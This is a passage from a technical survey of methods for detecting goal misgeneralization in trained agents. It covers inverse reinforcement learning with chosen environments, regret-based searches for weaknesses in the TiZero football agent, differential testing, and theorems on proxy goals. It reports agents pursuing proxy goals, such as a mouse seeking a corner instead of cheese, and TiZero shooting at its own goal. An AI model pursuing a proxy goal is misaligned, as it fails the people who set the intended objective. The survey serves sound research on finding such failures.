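The tangled maze scores zero even though the mouse's behavior there is unpredictable, because knowing its goal would not make the behavior easier to predict. The sealed maze has zero regret under the intended goal, but it still gives evidence about the mouse's goal, because a mouse that wants the corner will run to it.

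Expected information gain is an average over runs that have not yet happened, so a program must simulate runs for every candidate environment. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which chooses the starting state for an expert's next demonstration, treats each simulated run as a noisy measurement of a state's information gain. It uses Bayesian optimization to run more simulations from the states that could have the highest gain.

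### Finding the flaws in a designer's reward

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, used information gain to help people write reward functions. An engineer working on a self-driving car typically adjusts the reward until the car drives well in a chosen set of traffic scenes, then revises it after coming across a scene where the car drives badly. He and Dragan's program treats each version of the reward as evidence about the true reward and chooses the next scene for the engineer to look at.

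The program describes a reward by a list of weights w on known features of driving, such as speed and distance to other cars. It assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward w̃ if the car's best path under w̃ does well by the true weights w*:

P(w̃ | w*, θ) ∝ exp[β × R_w*(path that is best for w̃ in θ)]

R_w* is the total reward of the path under the true weights, and β sets how close to optimal the designer is. If the designer must write one reward for several scenes, the exponent adds up the totals. After each design, the program updates its belief:

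new P(w) ∝ old P(w) × P(w̃ | w, θ)

Suppose that two sets of weights, A and B, are equally likely, and that in some scene the best path under each set earns 10 under that set and 8 under the other. With β = 1, a designer whose true weights are A writes A with probability e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + e⁸), or 88%. Seeing the designer write A therefore raises the probability that A is the true set from 50% to 88%. On an empty road where A and B lead to the same path, the designer's choice would leave that probability at 50%.

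The next scene is the one with the greatest expected fall in entropy:

f(θ) = H[w | designs so far] − E H[w | designs so far and the next design in θ]

The program looks only one design ahead. It represents the belief by a sample of weight vectors, which it reweights and redraws after each design. It then scores a random batch of candidate scenes. To simplify the calculation, it assumes that the designer's next reward will be exactly the true one. It still needs a lot of computation, because it must plan a path for every sampled weight vector in every candidate scene.

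#### Simulated designers and robotics experts

In the experiments, a simulated car had to merge into the leftmost lane among traffic cones and cars moving at constant speed. The reward combined six features: speed, control effort, lane position, and closeness to other cars, obstacles and the edge of the road. The scenes differed in the starting positions of the cones and cars. He and Dragan compared their method with choosing scenes at random and with choosing the hardest scenes, defined as those with the most objects close to the car.

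With simulated designers, whose true weights the researchers knew, information gain led to lower regret than either alternative, and its estimate also outperformed the designer's latest reward. The advantage was statistically significant across six random sets of starting scenes. Some of the useful scenes looked easy, such as a road with only two other cars where the current reward made the car crash.

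He and Dragan then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds. The study produced 36 designs across the three ways of choosing scenes and three random seeds. Because nobody knew the experts' true weights, the researchers counted seven kinds of violation, such as colliding, leaving the road or stopping. Choosing scenes by information gain led to the fewest violations in new scenes. The study was small and the driving task simple, so it is better evidence that the method can work than of how much time it would save an engineering team.

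The chosen scenes also tended to be ones where the current reward failed, although the program did not select for failure. He and Dragan divided the current estimate's regret in the proposed scene by its average regret in deployment, and the ratio was highest when scenes were chosen for information gain. A scene is informative only if rewards that are still plausible lead to different paths, and the car's current path must then be poor under at least one of those rewards. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a related result, that if a policy has a substantial chance of being right in a state and a substantial chance of being badly wrong there, watching an expert act in that state yields at least a certain amount of information.

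In several of the scenes that the experts rated as the worst failures, the car broke none of the seven rules, though in some it narrowly missed another vehicle. A search that counted rule violations would have passed over these scenes. However, a program that uses only six features cannot propose a scene to reveal a preference about anything else. Designers can add a feature, but the program must then reinterpret every earlier design.

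### Why one environment is not enough

A tester cannot ask a trained agent to write down its reward function and has to work from behavior. Inverse reinforcement learning is the name for inferring a reward from the behavior of someone who is pursuing it, usually called the expert. The common model of an expert allows for some randomness. In state s, the expert picks action a with probability

π(a | s) = exp(c[Q(s, a) − V(s)])

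where Q(s, a) is the value of taking the action and then continuing well, V(s) is the value of the state, and c measures how consistently the expert prefers better actions. If c = 10, an action worth 0.1 more than another is 2.7 times as likely.

Since Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state s′, taking logarithms gives

R(s, a) = (1/c) log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

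Even a tester who knew π perfectly would not know V, and every choice of V gives a reward that explains the behavior equally well. In a maze of 49 squares, V is 49 unknown numbers, one for each square. For example, the mouse might get a bonus for every step toward the cheese and an equal penalty for every step away. Ignoring discounting, these add up to the same total on every route between the same two squares, so they don't change which route the mouse chooses.

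A second maze can reveal the difference. If the bonus belongs to the action of stepping north from a particular square, and a wall now blocks that step, a mouse that really received the bonus could collect it repeatedly by walking into the wall. More generally, a second environment gives a second equation with the same R and a different V. Setting the two expressions for R equal produces linear equations in 98 unknowns for the 49-square maze. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that the reward is determined, apart from an added constant, exactly when these equations have rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. For this maze, the required rank is 97. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) concludes that two environments with different transitions and discount factors are typically enough.

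These theorems assume that the observer knows the expert's exact policy. When the observer sees only a few runs, the choice of environments matters because some pairs will reveal the reward much sooner than others.

### A maze with three goals

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let a program choose the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task. The program doesn't know the reward function, so it averages regret over its belief P and looks for the environment where even the best compromise does badly:

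max_θ min_π E_R∼P [max_π′ V^R(π′; θ) − V^R(π; θ)]

The expression in brackets is the ordinary regret under one candidate reward. Expected return is linear in the reward, so the policy that minimizes average regret is optimal for the average reward function.

Suppose the program assigns equal probability to the cheese and the corner being the mouse's goal, the right goal gives a reward of 1, and the mouse has time to reach only one place. If the cheese is in the open, the best any policy can do is score 1 under one goal and 0 under the other, for an average regret of 0.5. If the cheese is in the corner, one policy satisfies both goals and the average regret is 0. If the cheese is sealed off, the average regret is also 0, because going to the corner is best under the corner goal and loses nothing under the cheese goal, since the cheese can't be reached. This criterion would therefore never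 choose the sealed maze, even though that maze had an information gain of 0.34 bits.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prefer regret to entropy because some uncertainty about the reward doesn't affect which behavior is best. A program that maximizes information may use demonstrations to learn the reward of a square that no good policy would visit. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if their criterion reaches zero, the average reward function leads to optimal behavior in every environment in the set. The exact reward may still be uncertain, but the remaining candidates no longer require conflicting behavior.

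The main illustration is a maze with three goal squares worth 1 each and some lava squares worth −1. The discount factor is 0.9, so a goal five steps away is worth about 0.59 and one eight steps away about 0.43. An expert in a fixed maze therefore goes to the nearest goal every time. Repeating the demonstration makes the observer more certain about that goal but reveals nothing about the other two.

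The program could add, remove or move obstacles but could not change the goals or the lava. It received two expert runs from each maze it chose. After the first maze revealed one goal, the program picked layouts in which the expert had to act differently. After three mazes, it had located all three goals and most of the lava. The fixed maze revealed only the nearest goal. Random mazes, in which each tile became an obstacle with probability 0.3, also failed to reveal all three, and some had no route to any goal.

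The program computes its belief by multiplying the probabilities of the observed actions under a noisy-expert model much like the one above. This is practical only in small mazes. For continuous control tasks, Kleine Buening and colleagues fitted a separate reward to the demonstrations from each environment and another to all of them together. They then chose the environment where the pooled reward did worst relative to the separate ones. They compared this method with choosing environments at random and with using only the unmodified base environment. Each method received 50 demonstrations. They then trained new policies on the learned rewards and tested them in ten unseen environments per task.

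| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | Base environment only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

A score of 100 matches the expert and 0 matches a random policy. In Hopper and HalfCheetah, randomly varied environments greatly improved on the base environment, and choosing the environments added nothing further. Choosing them clearly helped in the maze and Swimmer, where random variation helped little. Standard errors reach 13 points. In Swimmer, a network that copied the expert's actions scored 130, so inferring a reward had no advantage there.

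### Guarantees for active selection

Kleine Buening and colleagues did not prove how many demonstrations their method needs. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) proved a guarantee of this kind in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, for a finite set of environments and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. They look for a reward whose optimal policy does well under the expert's true reward, even in the worst environment of the set.

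#### Identifiable directions

The analysis starts from directions in the space of reward weights. A direction is a way of changing several weights at once, such as raising the value of the cheese and lowering that of the corner by the same amount. In a given environment, only some directions affect what the expert does. When the environment has no randomness of its own, a direction is identifiable if the change would add different amounts to the total reward of different runs.

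In the mouse's training mazes, the cheese is always in the corner, so raising the reward for the cheese and lowering the reward for the corner by the same amount leaves the total reward of every run unchanged. The split between the two rewards therefore can't be identified from those mazes. Moving the cheese makes it identifiable, because some runs then reach the cheese and others the corner.

For each environment, Villin and colleagues calculate an information matrix F_θ, which measures how strongly the expert's behavior responds to a change in each direction. They add up the matrices of the environments already used to get F, and score a new environment by

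g(θ) = largest eigenvalue of F^(−1/2) F_θ F^(−1/2)

An environment scores high if it gives information about a direction that earlier demonstrations left uncertain. Suppose ten demonstrations have given 10 units of information about the combined value the mouse places on the cheese and the corner, and 1 unit about the difference between those two values. Another ordinary maze would add 1 unit about the combined value and none about the difference, for a score of 1/10, or 0.1. A maze with the cheese moved might add only half a unit, but all of it about the difference, for a score of 0.5/1, or 0.5. After that demonstration, the same maze would score 0.5/1.5, or 0.33, so the program gradually moves on to other mazes.

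#### Warm-up and active phases

The information matrix depends on the expert's reward, which is unknown at first, so the method begins with a warm-up phase that shows the expert each environment in turn. Once the estimate of the reward is reliable enough, the active phase begins. The method calculates g(θ) from the current estimate, requests demonstrations in the environment with the highest score, and updates the estimate.

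Villin and colleagues prove that the shortfall in the worst environment then falls roughly in proportion to

d⋆ × d_U / (n × m)

where n is the number of rounds, m the number of demonstrations per round, d_U the number of identifiable directions across the whole set, and d⋆ a measure of how noisy the demonstrations are relative to the information they carry. Logarithmic factors are left out, and the result requires that the warm-up take at most half the rounds and that m not be too large. Twice as many demonstrations therefore roughly halve the limit on the shortfall. The number of environments affects only the length of the warm-up. For a method that cycles through the environments throughout, their analysis gives a limit proportional to the number of environments instead of d_U.

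The guarantee extends to environments outside the set, with an added error for directions that matter there but that no environment in the set can identify. Only a wider set of environments can reduce this error, no matter how many demonstrations are available.

#### The saving in demonstrations

In one experiment, Villin and colleagues generated sets of ten random environments with 20 states each and gave every method 100 demonstrations. The table shows the worst shortfall, multiplied by 100, across 1,000 unseen environments.

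| Method | Set with uniformly different environments | Set with unevenly different environments |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active selection after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Method of Kleine Buening and colleagues | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Cycling through the set | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

Choosing environments well matters most when some are nearly identical and others are unusual. In such sets, active selection concentrated on environments that were similar to many others and on the most isolated one. When all the environments revealed the same information, the selection method made no difference.

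The largest saving came from sets of 100 random mazes with three goal squares. Active selection without a warm-up did as well after 20 demonstrations as cycling did after 100, so the researchers reported needing up to five times fewer demonstrations. The two-phase method, which the theorem covers, took about 60 demonstrations to catch up with the variant that skipped the warm-up. The theorem doesn't predict the saving. The program had a separate weight for each of five actions in each of 49 squares, 245 in all, and the number of identifiable directions was probably close to 200 or more. With that many directions, the guaranteed limit for active selection is no better than the one for cycling through 100 mazes, so the evidence for the saving comes from the experiments.

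Active selection often chose mazes with no route to any goal. Such mazes can be informative because an expert with nothing to gain acts at random in an open layout. Its random actions show that all the squares it can reach are worth the same, which rules out many candidate rewards. Kleine Buening and colleagues had described these mazes as yielding no information.

### When the expert is a trained agent

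All three methods assume that the person they learn from is good at pursuing the goal. He and Dragan assume a nearly optimal designer and a known β. Villin and colleagues assume an expert who is optimal apart from a known amount of randomness. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume a similar expert, although in small problems they can estimate the randomness along with the reward. A trained agent suspected of having the wrong goal may not meet these conditions.

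Misjudging the amount of randomness is the mildest problem. In the noisy-expert model, behavior depends only on c multiplied by the reward, so an observer who assumes the wrong c gets the size of the reward wrong but still ranks the goals correctly. Villin and colleagues show that the upper limit on the resulting performance error grows with the square of the mismatch, so the limit for a 50% error in c is 25 times the limit for a 10% error. They also prove that no number of demonstrations removes this error. Their proof covers only experts whose behavior some nearby reward would explain.

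An agent's lack of skill can look like a preference. If the mouse cannot see cheese against a certain wall and runs on to the corner, the model counts the run as evidence that it prefers the corner. Repeating the run strengthens this wrong conclusion. If the mouse is assumed to have a 90% chance of following its goal, five runs to the corner give odds of 9⁵, or about 59,000 to 1, in favor of the corner. This calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but a trained network will tend to make the same mistake each time it faces the same maze. A single value of c also cannot represent an agent that is reliable in familiar mazes and poor in strange ones, and a search for informative environments may well favor strange ones. A tester can reduce the risk of error by choosing mazes in which both goals are easy to see and reach.

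The features and the list of candidate goals also have to be right. Wiens's warning about rival equations applies here, because probability tends to concentrate on the least bad hypothesis even if all of them are wrong. The maze network that Mini and colleagues studied went to the cheese or to the corner depending on the distances. A test with only "cheese" and "corner" as candidate goals could assign nearly all the probability to either one, depending on the mazes it used.

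A trained agent is easier to test repeatedly than a human expert. A tester can run it thousands of times in one maze and, with access to the network, read off its action probabilities in any state, which comes close to the complete policy that the identifiability theorems assume. Needing five times fewer demonstrations then matters much less. The step that takes the most computation is working out the best behavior for every candidate goal in every candidate level. Villin and colleagues' selection rule reuses policies that the program already computed while estimating the reward, whereas Kleine Buening and colleagues' rule has to compute new ones, and more of them in each round. Work from 2026 that scores levels for a trained agent against a list of goals also has to compute the best behavior for each goal in each level.

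## Searching finished game-playing agents for weaknesses, 2024 to 2026

In a game as complicated as football (soccer), no program can work out the best behavior for even one goal an agent might have, so a tester cannot easily score levels against a list of goals. The tester can still look for levels where the agent has high regret, meaning that another policy does much better. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) introduces MADRID, a method that searches for such levels for an agent that has finished training and avoids returning the same weakness repeatedly.

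### A grid of the worst levels

Quality-diversity search, as *Extract-QD Framework* (2025) defines it, looks for a collection of solutions that are both good and different from one another. The most widely used version, MAP-Elites, sorts solutions into a grid by features that the tester chooses. For mazes, these might be the number of walls and the length of the route to the cheese. Each cell holds the best solution found so far with those features, and the filled cells make up the archive. The program takes a stored solution, changes it slightly at random and scores the result. The new solution goes into its cell if the cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring solution. Each new solution is compared only with the one in its cell, so an easily found weakness cannot replace those in other cells.

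In MADRID, a solution is a level, and a good level is one with high regret. Each level is a starting position in a football match, described by the coordinates of the 20 outfield players and the ball, or 42 numbers. The grid divides the field into 160 cells according to where the ball is. It has a further dimension for the reference policy. There are 51 of these: 48 versions of the target agent saved during its training, and three scripted players that come with the game. The full archive therefore has 8,160 cells. The search works as follows:

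1. For each reference policy, put random starting positions into the grid and estimate the regret in each.
2. Pick a stored position together with its reference policy, and move the players and the ball by small random amounts.
3. From the new position, let the reference policy play against the target agent, and let the target agent play against a copy of itself.
4. Repeat the comparison four times and average the results to estimate regret.
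5. Find the cell for the new ball position and store the level there if the cell is empty or the new regret is higher.

The estimate of regret in a level θ is

V(reference, target; θ) − V(target, target; θ)

where V is 1 if the first team scores, −1 if it concedes and 0 if neither team scores. A goal ends the episode, which lasts at most 128 steps, compared with 3,000 in a full match. If the reference policy scores in three of the four runs and the fourth is goalless, its average is 0.75. If the target agent scores once and concedes once from the same position, its average is 0, and the regret is 0.75.

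A level can also reach a regret of 1 without the reference policy scoring, if the target agent concedes a goal to its own copy and the reference policy gets a goalless draw. Because the reference policy always plays against the target agent, high regret may mean that the target attacked badly from that position or that it defended badly against the reference policy.

### Weaker policies that beat TiZero

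The target agent was TiZero, which Lin, Huang and colleagues (*TiZero*, 2023) trained to play full 11-a-side matches in the Google Research Football simulator. It learned without human demonstrations, largely by playing against itself, and raised win rates by more than 30% over earlier systems. Training took 45 days on a large distributed system. Each outfield player receives 268 numbers describing the match and picks one of 19 actions, such as running in one of eight directions, sprinting, passing or shooting.

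Samvelyan and colleagues compared MADRID with two simpler searches. The first drew random positions and kept no archive. Its average regret was slightly below zero, meaning TiZero did slightly better than the reference policies on average. The second kept an archive but filled it with new random positions instead of altering stored ones. It matched MADRID early on, then fell behind because it could not build on the high-regret positions it had already found.

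A weaker reference policy did better than TiZero in about 90% of the levels that MADRID found. It scored against TiZero within 128 steps in about 70% of the runs on these levels. Most of the other runs were goalless, which Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, attributes to randomness in the game. These figures don't estimate how often TiZero fails in a match, because the search selected positions where TiZero did badly and did not favor positions that a real match would reach.

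Later versions of TiZero exposed higher regret than earlier ones, and the scripted players did about as well as versions from the middle of training. The scripted players were still useful because they played differently. They regularly passed to teammates who had a better chance of scoring, which TiZero tended not to do, and they shot without hesitating. An earlier version of TiZero can reveal only weaknesses that it doesn't share, and PAIRED's antagonist has the same limit. Because 48 of the 51 reference policies came from a single training run, the search could easily miss a weakness that TiZero had throughout that run.

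### Wrong goal or missing skill

Samvelyan and colleagues watched the highest-regret levels and described 11 weaknesses in TiZero. They did not say in these descriptions whether TiZero was pursuing the wrong goal or lacked a skill, but some of the evidence is relevant to that question.

TiZero often passed to teammates who were clearly offside, which gives the other team a free kick. From the same positions, the reference policies kept the ball, ran toward the goal and scored. Most of TiZero's passes would make sense without the offside rule, so it was probably trying to score but had not learned the rule. A tester could check this by turning the rule off in the simulator. If TiZero then scored from these passes, it would have the intended goal of scoring. If it kept passing forward without any benefit, it might have learned to value the pass itself.

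In other levels, TiZero shot at its own goal. This is harder to explain as a missing skill, because TiZero shoots in the right direction in ordinary matches. One possible proxy goal is to shoot at whichever goal is close. An agent with that proxy goal would shoot the wrong way throughout a region of the field, while an agent confused by an unusual arrangement of players would do so only in scattered cases. The archive sorts levels by ball position, so a tester could check for this pattern by counting own goals in each region. Samvelyan and colleagues describe examples but don't count them by region.

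The third weakness is defending against slow opponents. TiZero's players sprint all the time, and its defenders try to block opponents instead of tackling them. In one level, an opponent moved slowly past three defenders and scored. This looks like a missing skill, since TiZero trained mostly against versions of itself and may seldom have met an opponent that slowed down with the ball. Constant sprinting also explains another of the 11 weaknesses, in which TiZero misses easy chances by shooting at a full sprint while the reference policies slow down first, so some of the weaknesses share a cause.

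Most of the others also look like poor play, such as shooting from a narrow angle. A few could reflect either poor play or a different goal. In one level, the player with the ball sprinted back and forth in an endless loop. In another, one player attacked alone while the rest of the team ran back to defend. An agent that valued keeping the ball or staying in formation might behave like this, but so might a confused one. TiZero's training included reward shaping, which adds rewards for intermediate steps, so it could have learned such proxies.

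A reference policy's success shows that the level could be won, but not that TiZero had the skill to win it, which Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires. Even if the reference policy is an earlier version of TiZero, the final version may have lost the skill. The mouse that runs skilfully past the cheese to the corner is better evidence of goal misgeneralization, because its run shows that it has the skill to reach the cheese.

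### Lucky finds and fresh runs

Football has a lot of chance in it, and the same shot may go in or miss. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 10% of runs whatever the level, and a tester runs it four times in each of 1,000 levels. The probability of three or more mistakes in four runs is

4 × 0.1³ × 0.9 + 0.1⁴ = 0.0037

so about four levels will show an error rate of 75% or more by chance. A search that reports the worst levels will report these four, even though the agent has no particular weakness in any of them. This is selection bias: the runs that led the tester to choose a level also exaggerate how bad it is.

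Fresh runs correct the bias. If the tester runs the four levels four more times each and ignores the first results, the chance that any of them again shows three or more mistakes is about 1.5%. A level where the agent really fails 75% of the time would show three or more mistakes again with a probability of 74%. Rutherford and colleagues did this when they reran their agents on the levels where the agents had done worst.

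MAP-Elites is especially prone to selection bias because each cell keeps the highest of many noisy scores. *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022) notes that a lucky result can also put a solution in the wrong cell or keep out a better one. In *A Framework for Automatic Behavior Generation in Multi-Function Swarms* (2020), a search for swarm controllers filled 2,937 cells when it scored each controller once. Running the stored controllers 20 times each and sorting them again left only 823 cells filled. Scoring each controller five times during the search filled 1,957 cells, of which 857 remained after retesting. Some of the loss occurs because two controllers turn out to belong in the same cell, so not every lost entry was a bad controller.

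Running every candidate many times before storing it can slow the search. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023) found that this rule kept out unreliable solutions that could have led to better ones. Storing promising solutions early, re-testing them repeatedly, and removing those that did poorly in later tests worked better.

MADRID used four repeats per level, and Samvelyan and colleagues do not describe rerunning the levels in the final archive, so the 90% and 70% figures are probably too high by an unknown amount. The lead over the second baseline is more reliable, because that search also kept the highest scores from four repeats and had a similar chance to benefit from luck. The recurring weaknesses, such as constant sprinting, are also unlikely to be due to chance, though a single own goal might be.

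### Separating agent errors from impossible tasks

MADRID compares the agent with other trained or scripted players, and if those players all fail, the comparison does not show whether success was possible. Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, compare the agent with a planner instead. Their tool, AIProbe, is based on differential testing, in which software engineers give the same input to two independent systems and compare the outputs.

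AIProbe first generates environments and tasks. It divides the range of every adjustable feature, such as the grid size or the number of obstacles, into equal intervals and samples from each to cover the range evenly. It does not steer the sampling toward failures. Its planner then tries to solve each task. The planner estimates how many actions away the goal is, tries random sequences of about that length in the simulator, and continues from where they end. If a sequence leads to a crash or another failure, the planner goes back and tries a different one. It can take the same actions as the agent but doesn't use the agent's policy or model of the world, so the agent's mistakes don't affect its search. AIProbe records an agent error if the planner solves a task that the agent fails, and an environment error if the planner finds no solution.

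Mehta and colleagues tested intact agents and agents with planted faults. The faulty agents lacked part of the information they needed, had a faulty reward function, or had both faults. The table shows the averages for 10,000 generated tasks. In the lava domain, the agent must cross a grid without stepping into lava.

| Domain | Solvable tasks | Impossible tasks | Errors, intact agent | Errors, missing information | Errors, faulty reward | Errors, both faults |
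|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 9,975 | 25 | 263 | 120 | 125 | 96 |
| Cooperative navigation | 9,939 | 48 | 98 | 4,688 | 3,373 | 8,998 |
| Flappy Bird | 1,375 | 933 | 268 | 833 | 776 | 675 |
| Lava | 3,185 | 6,815 | 0 | 2,138 | 2,138 | 2,138 |

The lava results are the strongest evidence for the method. The intact agent solved every solvable task and failed only the 6,815 impossible ones. Counting failures alone would have given it a failure rate of two-thirds.

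In the same row, an agent that could not detect lava and an agent whose reward didn't penalize it failed equally often, probably because both took the shortest path through the lava. AIProbe records both as agent errors, so it cannot distinguish an agent that lacks information from one that has the wrong goal. Mehta and colleagues left out any finer diagnosis on purpose, arguing that a tester first needs to know whether the agent or the environment is at fault.

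Error counts can also mislead. In the aircraft domain, the faulty agents made fewer errors than the intact one, which the researchers attribute to the faulty agents flying faster and so avoiding collisions. These counts are also uncertain, because the paper gives 54 failures for the intact agent in one comparison and 483 in another.

The planner is reliable only in small, predictable worlds. In Flappy Bird, it ran out of time on about 7,700 of the 10,000 tasks. Its judgment that a task is impossible may also be unreliable. With a limit of 30 minutes per task, AIProbe's search labeled 817 Flappy Bird tasks impossible, but a breadth-first search, which tries every sequence of actions in order of length, established this for only 20 and timed out on most of the others. The planner could not handle a simulated two-legged walker at all because the physics engine did not always produce the same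 result from the same actions, a problem it would also have with football.

Mehta and colleagues also asked the language model GPT-4o to write 10,000 tasks that the agent would probably fail. These exposed more failures than evenly sampled tasks did (7,885 versus 1,238 for the intact Flappy Bird agent), but they covered only 62% of the domain's states instead of 99.9%. In the lava domain, the intact agent failed 8,793 of GPT-4o's tasks, but most of these were probably impossible, since the agent had solved every solvable task in the other test.

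### Evolving both sides

In MADRID, the tester picks the reference policies in advance, and the search varies only the levels. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (Anne, Turati and colleagues, 2026) describes searches of this kind as covering one side of a contest. Its method, GAME, evolves strategies for both sides in turn. It fixes 50 strategies for one side as opponents and finds up to 20 varied strategies for the other side against each. It then picks 50 of the new strategies as the next opponents, and the sides swap roles.

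The original version of GAME picked strategies that performed well and looked different from one another, using a vision model to compare pictures of the games. But how a strategy looks depends on its opponent, and a strategy that faced a weak opponent will seem strong. Anne and colleagues replaced this with a tournament in which all 1,000 strategies play the 50 previous opponents. For each strategy, the program ranks the opponents by how well the strategy did against them. The program then groups strategies with similar rankings, and the best from each group becomes an opponent in the next round.

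The experiments used Pong, a chase between a fast cat and a nimbler mouse, and a game with two pursuers and two evaders, and each was repeated 20 times. The best cat found with tournament rankings typically beat 57% of all the mice in a final tournament, compared with 42% for the best cat found by appearance and 40% for the best found by random choice. For every mouse, the set of cats found with rankings typically included one that could catch it, which was not true of the other two sets. Overall, choosing by appearance was no better than choosing at random.

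The rankings suggest a better way to decide whether two levels are different, which is to check whether the reference policies finish in a different order. MADRID treats two football positions as different if the ball is in different places, although both may expose the habit of sprinting. Suppose there are three mice: a skilled cheese-seeker, a clumsy cheese-seeker and a skilled corner-seeker. With the cheese in the corner of a difficult maze, the two skilled mice tie for first place, so the ranking depends on skill. With the cheese in plain view elsewhere, both cheese-seekers beat the corner-seeker, so the ranking depends on the goal.

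This method takes many more runs. The tournaments used a third of the 1.5 million games in each experiment. The players were also neural networks with hidden layers of only 32 and 16 units, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method would work on an agent like TiZero.

### Environments written by a language model

MADRID can move players and the ball, but it cannot invent a new kind of obstacle. In *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, writes whole environments as Python programs, and also writes the policies that act in them. In each round, the model proposes several altered versions of the current environment, and the system keeps the one where the current policies succeed least often. The model then writes several new policies for that environment, and the system keeps the best.

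The system runs every policy in every environment for 100 episodes. From the results, it calculates the mixture of policies with the highest success rate in its worst environment. The next environment must make this mixture fail. Because each score averages 100 episodes instead of four, chance has much less influence on which environment is chosen.

The mazes began as empty grids and became layouts where the agent had to fetch several keys and open locked doors in the right order. The driving scenes went from empty roads to crowded streets with drivers who braked abruptly or ran red lights. In one scene, the model placed a car that looked parked beside the road to confuse the policy.

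The system selects environments for low return, which can favor impossible ones, as in earlier methods. To prevent this, Sygkounas and colleagues use checks that the model may not change. In the mazes, a program searches for a route to the goal and confirms that the keys are reachable. In a navigation task, it checks that the gaps between obstacles are wide enough for the agent. In the driving scenes, the prompt requires the model to leave at least one safe way to drive and to keep a guard against pedestrians walking into the side of the car. These checks exclude impossible environments but not convoluted ones. The researchers suggest selecting for regret instead of low return in future work.

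Sygkounas and colleagues wanted to train better policies, and the evidence that they did is modest. In a simulated town not seen in training, the mixture succeeded in 71% of episodes and the latest single policy in 62%, averaged over two runs. In unseen mazes, both succeeded every time.

To test a finished agent, a tester could hold its policy fixed and use only the half of the system that writes environments. However, the prompts for navigation and driving include the current policies, which are readable programs, so the model can look for flaws in their logic. TiZero's policy is a neural network that can't be read this way. The model would have to work from records of the agent's behavior, as a model did when Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used it to find violations in control systems.

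## Regret search applied to goal misgeneralization, 2025

The searches on TiZero found positions where another policy did much better, but they did not show whether TiZero had the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied wrong goals directly, in mazes small enough for a program to compute the best possible return. They asked whether an adversary that maximizes regret, given no description of any proxy goal, would pick out the levels where pursuing a proxy goal goes wrong. They wanted to train the agent, so it kept learning while the adversary chose its levels.

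### Levels that separate two goals

Let R be the intended goal and R̃ a proxy goal. A level θ is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for R̃ there is also optimal for R:

argmax V^R̃(π; θ) ⊆ argmax V^R(π; θ)

Each side is the set of policies π with the highest return under that goal. An agent that pursues the proxy goal perfectly in such a level earns the full intended reward, so training there cannot discourage it. For a margin C of zero or more, a level is C-distinguishing if some policy π̃ that is optimal for R̃ satisfies

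V^R(π̃; θ) < max V^R(π; θ) − C

When C = 0, every level belongs to one of the two classes. If C is larger, some levels belong to neither, such as a level where the worst proxy-optimal policy loses 0.05 when C is 0.1.

In the cheese maze, eating the cheese earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts 128 steps. The proxy goal is to reach the top left corner.

| Maze | Policies that are optimal for the corner goal | Class |
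|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Those that take a shortest route to the corner, and so to the cheese | Non-distinguishing |
| Cheese elsewhere, corner reachable | Include one that runs to the corner and stays there | Distinguishing |
| Cheese elsewhere, corner walled off | All, because none can reach the corner | Distinguishing |
| Cheese on the only route to the corner | All, because eating the cheese ends the episode | Distinguishing |
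| Cheese walled off | Irrelevant, because no policy can earn any reward | Non-distinguishing |

These classes describe what training can correct, which differs from what a test can reveal. If the corner is walled off, a corner-seeking mouse has nothing to aim for and may wander into the cheese, so its run may be weak evidence of its goal. Conversely, the maze with the cheese walled off is non-distinguishing, although its information gain was 0.34 bits.

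### Why a wrong goal can look nearly optimal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues write α for the share of distinguishing levels in training and β for their share in deployment. The dangerous case is when α is near 0 and β is near 1. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. Because training never finds exactly the best policy, they assume it may end with any policy whose average return is within a tolerance ε of the best.

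The paper's first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximizes average return over a fixed mixture of levels. If α ≤ ε, training may end with a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal in every level but whose return on the intended goal in deployment is more than β × C below the best possible.

The proof constructs such a policy. It pursues the proxy goal in every level, in a way that loses more than C in distinguishing levels and nothing in the rest. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training, and the policy can lose at most 1 in each, so its average shortfall in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels.

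Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of the training mazes and the tolerance is 0.02. A corner-seeking mouse loses at most 0.01 on average, so training may stop there. If the cheese is away from the corner in 95% of the deployment mazes, and the mouse loses more than 0.9 in each of those, it loses more than 0.85 on average.

The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. Many policies lie within the tolerance, including some that seek the cheese, and the theorem does not predict which one a neural network will learn.

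### Why the largest regret exposes it

The second theorem concerns policies that minimize the largest regret an adversary can produce by choosing the levels. If a policy's largest regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its average intended return is within ε of the best achievable on every mixture of levels from the level space, including any mixture that occurs in deployment.

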